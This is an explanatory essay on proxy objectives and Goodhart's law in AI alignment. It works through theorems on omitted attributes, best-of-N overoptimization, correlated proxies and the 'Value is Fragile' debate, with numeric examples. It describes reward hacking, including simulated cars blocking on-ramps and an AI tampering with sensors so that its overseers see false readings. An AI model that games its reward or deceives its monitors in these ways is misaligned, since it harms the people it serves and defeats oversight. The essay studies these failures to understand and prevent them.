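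A curve in production can cause the same loss as a curve in people's preferences. Happiness and beauty are perfect substitutes, so utility isn't curved, but each gets harder to produce as its amount grows. If we measure each by the resources spent on it, 2^x and 2^y, the example becomes the planner's town with the product rule, twenty units of effort and a floor of one unit. The best split is ten and ten, the planner chooses nineteen and one, and the kept fraction is 44% in both versions. Removing the floor under beauty corresponds to letting friendship fall to zero, which makes the product zero.

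### Compactness and the bottom of the scale

Neth argues that compactness is too strong a requirement because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. For example, if utility can never fall below −1, every feasible state has utility of at least −1. Without floors, the set of these states extends to minus infinity, so it is not compact.

His illustration replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks the states exactly as before, so the best state and the planner's final state are the same. But compactness now fails, and the planner's loss falls from 36% of the best attainable utility to about 1.3%. The kept fraction is still 44%. A condition that depends on the scale of utility cannot explain why the planner's choice is bad.

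Compactness also doesn't guarantee a loss. The example satisfies it, yet maximizing happiness still improves slightly on a start of two units each, because the floor at zero limits how much people can lose. A floor of −0.3 would turn the gain into a small loss, so the result depends on exactly where the floor is, which is hard to know.

When compactness fails, the proxy may do no harm, as with the planner who chose the ideal policy by accident because comfort was always worth twice as much as friendship. In Neth's version, x + y is at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. In the same world, though, a planner who maximizes x and ignores y ends with a utility of 5 instead of 10 if the floors are at zero, and each unit by which the floor of y is lowered reduces that utility by one more. The "if and only if" in Theorem 2 covers all incomplete proxies together. Where compactness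 fails, at least one of them does not lead to unlimited loss, but others may. The NeurIPS meta-review recorded concerns that the conditions were not very transparent and about how well the results apply to the real world.

### Two weaker conditions

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that keep the actual floors. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state that maximizes true utility has some omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to a best state, so the ideal proxy loss is positive. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then leads to a state worse than today's, so the actual proxy loss is also positive.

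| Case | Ideal loss | Actual loss | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's town, sum rule | 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Planner's town, product rule, floor of 1 | 16 | 16 | Holds | Holds |
| Same town, effort grows from 10 to 40 | 361 | −14 | Holds | Fails |
| Happiness and beauty, start at (2, 2) | 2.4 | −0.25 | Holds | Fails |
| Happiness and beauty, start at (3, 3) | 2.4 | 1.75 | Holds | Holds |

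Neither condition depends on an arbitrary scale. Minimal Balance still holds after any change that leaves the same states best, and Actual Balance still holds after any change that preserves the ranking of states.

Minimal Balance is easy to accept, but it implies very little about the size of the loss. The town with ten attributes and σ = 10 satisfies it, even though omitting one attribute there is equivalent to losing only about 1% of the resources. Neth defends the condition by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget, since a good settlement would not leave everyone the proxy ignores with nothing.

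Actual Balance implies a real loss, but this is close to circular, because to know that the condition holds, one must already know that nothing feasible would make up for losing the omitted attribute completely. Neth finds the condition plausible because the present world is fairly well-rounded and there is usually some reason for the way things are. That argument is stronger if the planner can only rearrange what the town already has than if it can make the town four times as productive. In the third row of the table, growth alone makes the condition fail.

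### When the omitted attributes keep some weight

Theorem 1 assumes that the robot gives omitted attributes no weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study an AI agent whose training has partly succeeded. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns, and true utility is a weighted sum of them. A fraction λ of the agent's objective comes from an evaluation that covers only some dimensions, and the rest comes from true utility, so an omitted dimension keeps 1 − λ of its proper weight. Wang and Huang prove that omitted dimensions never get more effort than they should and usually get less, and that total quality is below the best attainable. However, the effort spent on omitted dimensions need not fall to zero.

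In the recommender example, the loss depends heavily on λ. Suppose the evaluation covers ad revenue and engagement quality and weighs them correctly. If λ is 0.5, the system ends with about 6.3 each of ad revenue and engagement quality and 3.2 each of diversity and well-being. The total is 19.0, which is 5% below the best. If λ is 0.9, the total is 15.5, a loss of 23%, which is not much better than the 29% loss from ignoring diversity and well-being altogether.

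Wang and Huang also argue that distortion grows as agents get more tools, because the possible combinations of tools multiply faster than anyone can evaluate them. That doesn't mean the loss must grow too. With λ at 0.5 and only two of a hundred equally important attributes under evaluation, the loss in the same kind of example is under 1%, because two attributes can absorb only a limited amount of the effort.

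Including every attribute with the wrong weights can be worse than leaving some out. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves that, if the feasible states are bounded, then for each state on the frontier there is a proxy that rises with every attribute people value and leads to that state. In the recommender example with floors at zero, the worst state on the frontier has 10 units of one attribute and none of the others, for a total of 10, compared with 14.1 when two attributes are forgotten. The theorem proves only that these proxies exist, not how likely anyone is to end up with one.

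### Holding the rest still or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete proxy can raise true utility if the robot must keep the omitted attributes constant, because a suitable proxy then rises only when true utility rises. Suppose the recommender starts with 3 units each of ad revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. If it must hold the last two at 6, it can raise the first two to about 3.7 each, which brings the total to 19.5. This condition is difficult to meet because the robot must preserve things that nobody has listed.

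Their other remedy is to change the proxy along the way. From the same start, ad revenue and engagement quality have the highest sensitivity, and a robot that wastes nothing can do some good by maximizing them. If it takes equally from diversity and well-being, the total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls toward 14.1. Someone who intervened when the total reached 20 would get the best result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best state if the proxy always consists of the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds everything else constant. If the robot may waste resources, only switching it off at once guarantees against a loss.

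Neth objects that choosing those attributes means measuring all of them, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to tell if the harm takes years to appear, as it might when the town's choirs close.

### Catastrophe with bounded utility

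Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a pessimistic conclusion without assuming unbounded utility. In their model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer specifies a proxy reward once, before the agent learns which outcomes its environment makes possible. A highly capable agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

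Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or what people want. It is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is an agent that skillfully maximizes an arbitrary objective, which might leave the world with almost no value to anyone. They assume that the second result is much worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

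Their main theorem gives the minimum information the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold. This minimum is the product of a factor that grows as acceptable outcomes get rarer and 1/p, where p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. In effect, the designer needs a list of acceptable outcomes long enough to include one that turns out to be attainable.

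This minimum depends heavily on the values chosen. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 for arbitrary objectives and a p of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues have far larger amounts in mind, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives a terabyte per outcome only if the baseline is smaller than one divided by 2 to the power of several trillion.

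The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. In the planner's town, this would mean that knowing how good life is with nine units of comfort and one of friendship reveals nothing about life with 8.9 and 1.1. A true utility that rises smoothly with comfort and friendship violates this assumption, whether the two are substitutes or complements. A proxy that counts everything except friendship would contain information about a vast number of outcomes. The theorem therefore supports concern about objectives that people must specify outcome by outcome, but it doesn't determine how much is lost when an objective omits one attribute.

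Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same reward and different groups have independent rewards. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a whole group. They argue that the required information could still be enormous, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar outcomes probably are too. In the extreme case they consider, either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are, so grouping doesn't raise p. If a capable agent could usually reach some member of a large group, p would be much higher and the minimum information required would be much lower.

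Both theorems also require the proxy to stay fixed and the set of good outcomes to be independent of the set of attainable ones. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting the agent's optimization can help even when the proxy contains very little information. If some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others, some combination of proxy and degree of optimization does better than acting without information.

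## When an approximately right objective gives an approximately good result

An omitted attribute can fall to its minimum with little loss if true utility hardly depends on it. More generally, a planner whose objective is only slightly wrong for every outcome it could choose gets an only slightly worse result, however hard it optimizes. This holds for both substitutes and complements, but it is difficult to make the error small for every outcome.

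### Twice the error

Suppose the proxy P is never more than ε above or below true utility U at any state the planner can reach. Let A be the best attainable state and B the state that maximizes the proxy. Then:

- U(B) is at least P(B) − ε, because the proxy is at most ε too high at B.
- P(B) is at least P(A), because B maximizes the proxy.
- P(A) is at least U(A) − ε, because the proxy is at most ε too low at A.

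Together, these steps show that U(B) is at least U(A) − 2ε. If the best attainable state has a utility of 100 and the proxy is within 3 of true utility everywhere, the planner ends with at least 94. No better bound holds without further assumptions. For example, if A has a utility of 100, B has a utility of 94 and the proxy scores both at 97, the planner may well pick B.

A similar bound holds for a series of choices made over time. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound on the loss for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. A reward error of ε at each step contributes 2ε/(1 − γ) to this bound, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, the weights of all the steps add up to 100 and the contribution is 200ε, which is again 2ε per unit of weight.

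Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable if it never ranks one policy above another when true reward ranks them the other way. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains, they proved that when policies can vary continuously, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and ones equivalent to the true reward. (On a finite set of policies, others usually exist.) Almost every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable, but if a proxy is within ε of true utility everywhere, hacking it loses at most 2ε of true utility.

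### Dropping a term or a factor

If true utility is a sum of separate terms and the proxy drops one, the error is the missing term. Suppose the missing term varies by at most r across all attainable states. Adding the midpoint of its range to the proxy changes none of the planner's choices but brings the proxy within r/2 of true utility in every attainable state. The planner therefore loses at most r in true utility by maximizing the proxy.

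The actual loss is often smaller than the full range of the omitted term. Suppose comfort and friendship each contribute the square root of their amount to utility, and the town has ten units of effort to divide between them. Friendship's term ranges from 0 to 3.16, so a planner who omits it can lose at most 3.16. Utility actually falls from 4.47 to 3.16, a loss of 1.31. The loss is smaller because the best plan gives friendship only five units, and the planner who omits friendship puts those five units into comfort instead.

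The range depends on the floor. In the earlier example, where x units contribute 1 − e^(−x) and friendship can fall to −5, the friendship term ranges from about −147 to 1, and the planner loses nearly all of that range. The bound is compatible with the theorems about ever lower floors because r grows as the floor drops.

A small r also guarantees only that the loss of utility is small. That loss can still be equivalent to a large loss of resources, as in the rich town where each attribute had a ceiling.

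Dropping a factor from a product is more dangerous. Suppose true utility is comfort multiplied by a fifth of friendship. Today's town has five units of each, so the friendship factor is exactly 1 and comfort alone equals true utility there.

| Comfort, friendship | Proxy | True utility | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5.1, 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 6, 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 9, 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
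| 10, 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

As the friendship factor nears zero, true utility does too, and the error approaches the full value of the proxy. The highest true utility possible in this town is 5, so an ε of 10 makes the bound useless.

The problem, though, is that the missing factor can be zero, not that it multiplies the others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the same argument then shows that if the missing factor always lies between positive numbers m and M, the planner keeps at least m/M of the best attainable utility. For example, leaving out a factor that varies only between 0.9 and 1 reduces utility by at most 10%.

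### Familiar states and attainable ones

Suppose someone tests comfort as a proxy in the town as it is today, where friendship varies between 4.9 and 5.1 units. The tester never finds an error much above 0.1 and concludes that the town can lose at most about 0.2 if the planner maximizes comfort. The planner then chooses nine units of comfort and one of friendship, and the town loses 3.2.

The proof is sound, but it requires the proxy to be close to true utility at every state the planner can reach, and the tester checked only states near the present one. Comfort approximates true utility well near the present state but not farther away. A proxy that was equally rough everywhere would have done far less damage. The requirement also gets stricter as planners get more capable, because a planner who can rebuild the town can reach states that a town council can't.

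Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people can generally use a metric to improve a system, but past some point further optimization is useless or harmful. Neth calls a proxy locally valid if raising it near the starting point also raises true utility. Comfort would be locally valid in a town that began with three units of comfort and seven of friendship, but only until the town had five of each.

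*When is Goodhart catastrophic* instead treats the error as random. Its proxy is true utility plus independent noise with no upper limit, so no ε bounds the error. Choosing states with very high proxy scores still works if extreme errors are rare enough, but fails if they are common enough compared with extreme values of true utility. One commenter objects that the independence is implausible, because a proxy usually tracks true utility in the ordinary circumstances for which people chose it and may be unrelated or even opposed to it elsewhere. The planner's town fits this objection, because the error there is zero today and grows steadily as friendship disappears.

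### Rewards learned from examples

AI developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a piece of behavior, and then optimize another system to score highly on it. They can measure the reward model's average error on examples, but the 2ε bound depends on its largest error.

An objective can be accurate on average and still give a bad result when it is optimized. Suppose a reward model scores a language model's responses from 0 to 1 and is exactly right about all of them except a worthless one, which is the only response it scores 1. If the language model gives that response once in 10,000 tries, the reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Suppose a developer then draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. The developer will keep the worthless response about 1% of the time with 100 draws and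 almost every time with 100,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no way of selecting responses escapes this problem entirely. For any method, there is a case in which the loss, compared with some better policy, is at least

¼ × √C × (root-mean-square error)

where C measures how rare the better policy's responses are in the language model's own output. If the better policy always gives a response that the language model gives once in 10,000 tries, C is 10,000, and an error of 0.01 can mean a loss of 0.25. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how often anything like it occurs. But when Huang and colleagues tried best-of-N on grade-school math problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They also designed a method that penalizes straying from the language model's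 usual output, and its accuracy didn't fall with more draws.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softer rule that picks one of the N responses at random but favors high scores. Their bound on the loss measures error in the scores in a way that depends on how strongly the rule favors high ones. As the rule gets closer to a purely random pick, this measure approaches the mean squared error. When the rule always takes the top score, it is the largest error on any response, as in the 2ε proof. In their experiment with a small language model and a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and softer selection reduced the fall.

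A policy can also perform well on average during training while pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers shifts in the mix of situations that separate the proxy from the true goal. In that setting, a policy can still pursue the proxy if it only comes close to the highest possible average value, but not if it comes close to minimizing its largest expected shortfall.

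The earlier *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure of closeness that gives rare situations as much weight as common ones. It treats each reward function as an arrow, with one coordinate for every action in every situation, and measures the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true one, ignoring differences that no policy can affect. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

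Total reward in this setting is a plain sum of the time a policy spends on each action in each situation, multiplied by the reward for it. Maximizing the proxy can still do harm. If the angle is below 90 degrees, true reward rises at first. Once the policy reaches a limit of what is possible, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that limit, and true reward may then fall. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments, which used small simulated environments and randomly chosen rewards. As in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the limits on what was attainable caused the loss, even though true utility had no complementarity.

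If developers know an upper limit on the angle, they can stop training before any true reward consistent with that limit starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this avoids the harm, and it always did in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Their general bound on the loss is D − d cos θ, for rewards of length 1, where D is the greatest distance between any two policies, d is the distance covered in training and θ is the angle. The bound is loose, because even with a perfect proxy it is zero only if training covers the greatest possible distance.

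Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that real proxies are rarely within a constant of the true reward everywhere. They require only that the two correlate in the situations that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars are rewarded for raising average speed, which normally goes with shorter commutes. The cars learn to block the on-ramps, which speeds up highway traffic but leaves everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In their pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political damage from some decisions, and in their diabetes simulation, it puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.

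The remedy is again to penalize unfamiliar behavior. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) under the best penalty of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues recommend.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward maximized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

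The penalty for departing from familiar behavior prevented the harm in all three simulations. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and diabetes simulations, but only 16% in the pandemic simulation, whose omission is the most similar to the planner's.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. It depends on the correlation r between proxy and true reward and on χ², a measure of how differently the new policy and the base policy distribute their time. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the improvement in true reward is at least

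(proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy improvement of 0.9, true reward improves by at least 0.38. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, which raises the guaranteed improvement in this example to 0.46. Both guarantees hold only if the new policy stays within situations that arise under the base policy. As Liu and colleagues point out, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in other situations, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

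### Betting on one value

A planner may be unsure which of several candidate objectives is right. Suppose only one thing matters, either friendship or beauty, and the planner thinks there is a 60% chance that it is friendship. The planner has ten units of effort, and each can produce one unit of friendship or one unit of beauty.

If value is proportional to the amount produced, putting everything into friendship has an expected value of 6, compared with 5 for an even split. Friendship would still get everything if its probability were 50.1%. *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that this isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who cared only about beauty might accept a rule of backing the more likely candidate before knowing which one that would be. If the probabilities are accurate, the rule backs the right value 60% of the time, so the right value gets 6 units on average, compared with 5 under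 an even split.

With diminishing returns, it pays to spread the effort.

| Value of x units | Expected value, all on friendship | Expected value, even split | Best division (friendship, beauty) | Expected value, best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 5 | 10, 0 | 6 |
| x^0.9 | 4.77 | 4.26 | 9.8, 0.2 | 4.77 |
| √x | 1.90 | 2.24 | 6.9, 3.1 | 2.28 |
| log x | Minus infinity | 1.61 | 6, 4 | 1.63 |

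Uncertainty between two linear values produces a weighted sum of them, so the planner should treat friendship and beauty as perfect substitutes even though only one of them matters. With square roots, ignoring beauty is equivalent to losing 31% of the effort, exactly what the formula for the kept fraction gives at σ = 2. In the second row, slightly diminishing returns change very little. The planner should then give beauty only about a sixtieth of its effort, and giving it none loses almost no expected value.

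Projects that serve both values can make compromise worthwhile even without diminishing returns. Suppose each unit of effort spent on a choir produces 0.7 units of friendship and 0.5 of beauty. Spending all ten units of effort on the choir has an expected value of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2, which is higher than the expected value of spending them all on friendship.

The bet also depends on how the planner compares the candidates. If a unit of effort produced two units of beauty, betting on beauty would have an expected value of 8, and the planner would put all its effort into the less likely value because it is easier to produce. *When Goodharting is optimal* suggests rescaling the candidates to prevent this, although every standard way of rescaling introduces its own distortions. If the planner can find out what matters before committing any effort, it should do that first, because knowing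 the answer would raise the expected value in the linear case from 6 to 10.

None of this helps if the right objective isn't among the candidates. A planner unsure whether to pursue comfort or beauty may divide its effort sensibly between them and still give nothing to friendship. Simple objectives are easier to think of than complicated ones, so the right one may well be missing from the list or have too low a probability. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes this as probably the most important problem to solve.

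## Imagined futures that lack one value

Several writers have tried to judge how bad it is to leave out a value by imagining a distant future that has nearly everything people care about but lacks one thing.

The best-known attempt is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the future will contain almost nothing of value unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, including the standards people use to revise those morals. He is responding to readers who would gladly leave the future to alien minds with their own goals. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings trading unimaginable goods, but he argues that the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value, which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would not share.

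A paperclip maximizer ignores everything people care about, so it doesn't show how much is lost when only one value is left out. Yudkowsky also makes a bolder claim, that a mind could have almost all human values and still create a worthless future because it lacks one. He gives three cases, in which the missing value is boredom, contact with reality or conscious experience.

### Boredom, reality and consciousness

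Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind without it finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. Whether this is a disaster depends on how much value a replay adds. If the thousandth is as good as the first, nothing is lost. The loop is nearly worthless only if replays add almost nothing, so that each kind of experience has its own term in true utility, with a low ceiling. Suppose there is room for a million experiences and only the first of each kind counts. The loop then has a millionth of the value of a future with a million different experiences. The loss is almost total even though utility is additive, and only the value of one superb experience remains.

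One objection is that any successful mind would seek novelty even if no one specified it, since boredom presumably evolved because it was useful. Yudkowsky replies that an efficient maximizer explores only as much as it needs to and spends the rest of its time on the best option it has found. With a thousand kinds of experience and a million turns, trying each kind once takes 0.1% of the time, and the favorite can fill the rest. A changing world would require more exploration, but a powerful enough mind could stop its surroundings from changing. Similarly, the planner who keeps the choir because friends make people healthier keeps only as much friendship as health requires.

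In the case about reality, a mind wants the feelings that people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky thinks the future would be good if the mind pursued both the feelings and the things they are about. This suggests that feeling and fact are complements, like a left and a right shoe, or parts of what the philosopher G. E. Moore called an organic unity. But the story also fits a milder rule, in which a pleasant feeling may have some value by itself and more if it is true. If being true adds as much value as the feeling has by itself, the deluded mind keeps half the value. Readers have only their own judgment of the story to decide between the two rules.

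The mind in the last case makes real discoveries, but it has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. If it is, he thinks its universe might as well not exist. This suggests that consciousness multiplies the other values, so the total is zero without it.

A plain sum would give nearly the same result, though. Joy, love and friendship all require somebody to feel them, so removing consciousness removes them all. If eight of ten equally important attributes need a conscious subject, a universe without consciousness loses 80% of its value under a plain sum, even with no complementarity. The case about reality has the same problem, because it takes away real discovery, love and friendship together.

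Thought experiments like these have an advantage over evidence from everyday choices because they let us consider an attribute at its lowest possible level, where an omitted one may end up. Everyday choices mostly involve having a little more or less of something. But to learn about the shape of utility, we would have to imagine losing one good while keeping everything else. Friendship is a better test than consciousness, because a person without friends can still enjoy food, music and work. Yudkowsky's futures also last until the end of time, so people may be dismayed partly by their permanence.

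He writes that there is more than one value whose loss alone would destroy all value, but that not every value is like this. Many of the others could be replaceable. Suppose people have twenty values, of which three are essential. A planner who forgets one at random has a 15% chance of ruining the future, and a planner who forgets five at random has a 60% chance. Even if we accept all three cases, they don't establish how likely a particular omission is to destroy all value.

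### Leaving a value out or getting it slightly wrong

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019) that Yudkowsky's cases cover very few of the ways an objective can be slightly wrong, because they all exclude a value entirely. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she adds that value may survive smaller errors even if setting one component to zero would destroy it. She thinks these smaller errors are more likely in an AI system that has learned from many examples.

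Grace compares values to faces. A person who lists human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. An AI system trained on photographs rarely leaves out a nose. Almost all the computer-generated faces she looked at were normal, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. She also struggles to describe a small error in values that would be catastrophic. A machine might have a slightly different idea of justice, or care a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy, but she doubts that either would ruin the world.

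The example of the planner's town shows when she is right. If true utility is comfort times friendship, with the floor at zero, the two deserve equal weight. The table shows the fraction of utility kept when the planner underweights friendship, depending on how easily the planner thinks one can replace the other.

| Weight on friendship (correct: 50%) | Planner multiplies (σ = 1) | Planner assumes σ = 5 | Planner adds (σ infinite) |
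|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 99.5% | 89% | 0% |
| 40% | 98% | 64% | 0% |
| 10% | 60% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When values are complements, leaving one out entirely is disastrous, but a small error in weighting them need not be. A planner who understands that comfort can't replace friendship can get the weights noticeably wrong and do little harm. The same error destroys the town if the planner treats the two as perfect substitutes. An AI system that learns people's values from examples therefore has to learn how those values combine, as well as which ones to include.

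In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept the 2ε bound but expect a different kind of error. A learned objective may be almost perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few, such as one where an AI system has tampered with the cameras and other sensors so that everything looks fine. People who see only the readings would approve, and training on their approval would reward the tampering.

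Such an objective leaves out whether things are as they appear, as in Yudkowsky's case about reality. This can happen even if nobody forgets a value, because the examples used in training don't distinguish a good world from a convincing imitation.

Jenner and Treutlein also question the comparison with faces. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas people want powerful AI systems to do things that nobody has done before. One way to achieve this is to search for whatever scores highest, but the picture that scores highest on a face-recognition program doesn't look like a face. Grace's comparison is therefore good evidence that learning from examples avoids gross omissions in familiar situations, but much weaker evidence about what a maximizer would find in unfamiliar ones.

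Even there, people might correct the error in time. *But exactly how complex and fragile* describes a race between the growth of AI systems' influence and the speed at which people can fix their goals. Law and social pressure already restrain companies and individuals whose aims differ from everyone else's. Grace suggests that if AI systems gained control only after people had corrected their goals many times, the result might be a utopia that falls short of the best one imaginable. This could still be a large ideal loss, but people would be far better off than they are today.

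### Futures that some people would choose

Some people see value in the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that some of his friends approve of repeating the best experience forever, or of living in an experience machine, which provides wonderful experiences with no contact with reality. The endless loop is close to ideal for someone who thinks a replay is as good as the original. Carlsmith also knows a few people who care much less about consciousness than Yudkowsky does. These friends and Yudkowsky might change their minds after long reflection, but Carlsmith notes that nobody has shown they would end up agreeing.

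Yudkowsky has also suggested that value is fragile in many other directions. Carlsmith recounts that Yudkowsky once wrote that if someone began to alter an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. The closest Carlsmith found to a formal argument for this was "extremal Goodhart". Two objectives may agree about the options people normally face but be unrelated across the far larger set available to a powerful maximizer. The state with the highest proxy score would then be no better, on average, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

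The extremal argument doesn't fit the case of one omitted attribute well. A planner who maximizes comfort reaches a state with as much comfort as possible, which is very far from random. In the town with ten equally important attributes, where utility is the sum of their square roots, omitting one leaves the town as well off as if it had 90% of its resources and divided them among all ten, however hard the planner optimizes. The future would be worthless only if the other nine attributes lost their value without the tenth, and the extremal argument gives no reason to believe they would.

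Carlsmith also applies the argument to people. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. If every small difference in values were fatal under extreme optimization, nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after reading a book that changed them slightly.

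Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and expects that a great many people would create something far better than paperclips. If he is right, a future can be valuable despite at least some of the differences between people's values, and those differences give a rough idea of how much error is tolerable. We can learn little from them about leaving a value out entirely, because most people give at least some weight to friendship, novelty and truth.

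In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimization of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a nearly worthless world. He replies that developers can instead aim for AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that those refusals have to be reliable only in situations the systems actually meet. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in a machine that is smarter than people and has alien motives. His proposal would make extreme optimization of a flawed objective less likely, but it wouldn't reduce the loss if that happened.

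### Five factors multiplied or averaged

In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones would then fall far short for lack of diversity, and a world of happy, varied drones would fall short for lack of autonomy.

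Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile of this model as the best feasible future, and they call a future mostly great if it has at least half that value. With five independent random factors, the best feasible future is worth about 0.48 and the average future is worth 0.03, or about 7% as much. The table shows the results when the same five random numbers are combined in other ways.

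| Value of the future | Expected value | 99.9th percentile | Chance of a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the factors | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Smallest factor | 0.17 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Fifth root of the product | 0.40 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Average of the factors | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

Averaging the five factors instead of multiplying them raises the chance of a mostly great future from 1.6% to 69%, but complementarity accounts for less than half of that gap. Taking the fifth root of the product raises the chance to 41% just by changing the scale, since the root ranks all futures in the same order and is still zero if any factor is zero. A future that scores 0.5 on every factor is worth 0.03 under the product and 0.5 under its fifth root, so the plain product gives a low value to futures that are mediocre on every factor as well as to those that lack one.

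If value is measured by the gambles people would take, someone who accepts the plain product should prefer a 4% chance of a perfect future and a 96% chance of extinction to a guaranteed future that is halfway to perfect on every factor. Many people who think happiness is worthless without autonomy would refuse that gamble.

The range of the factors matters more than the assumption that they are independent. A civilization wise enough to get one factor right may well get the others right too. If all five always had the same value, the product would average 0.17, and 13% of futures would be mostly great. If the factors were independent but each varied only between 0.8 and 1, the product would average 0.59 and never fall below 0.33.

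A planner with an incomplete objective pushes the omitted factor to its floor and raises the rest, rather than drawing the factors at random. If the floor is 0.1 and the other four factors reach 1, the future is worth 0.1 when measured by the product of the factors, 0.63 by the fifth root of that product and 0.82 by the average.

Forethought supports multiplication with two comparisons. The first is with the distribution of wealth, which looks roughly as it would if many factors multiplied to produce it, but this is evidence about how people become rich, not about how much different goods are worth in combination. The second is with people who have chronic pain or severe depression but whose lives otherwise go well. Their overall well-being may be closer to that of an average life than to that of an excellent one. This comparison is more relevant, but pain is a harm rather than a missing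 good, and depression spoils the enjoyment of nearly everything else.

### Demanding views without complements

Forethought calls a moral view fussy if, by that view's standards, a mostly great future is very unlikely (perhaps less than a 1% chance) unless people make a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes. The more likely such a future is without that effort, the more easygoing the view. Forethought finds that only one of four main kinds of view is easygoing.

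| How value depends on resources | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, with no ceiling | Fussy | Nearly all reachable resources must go to nearly the best use |
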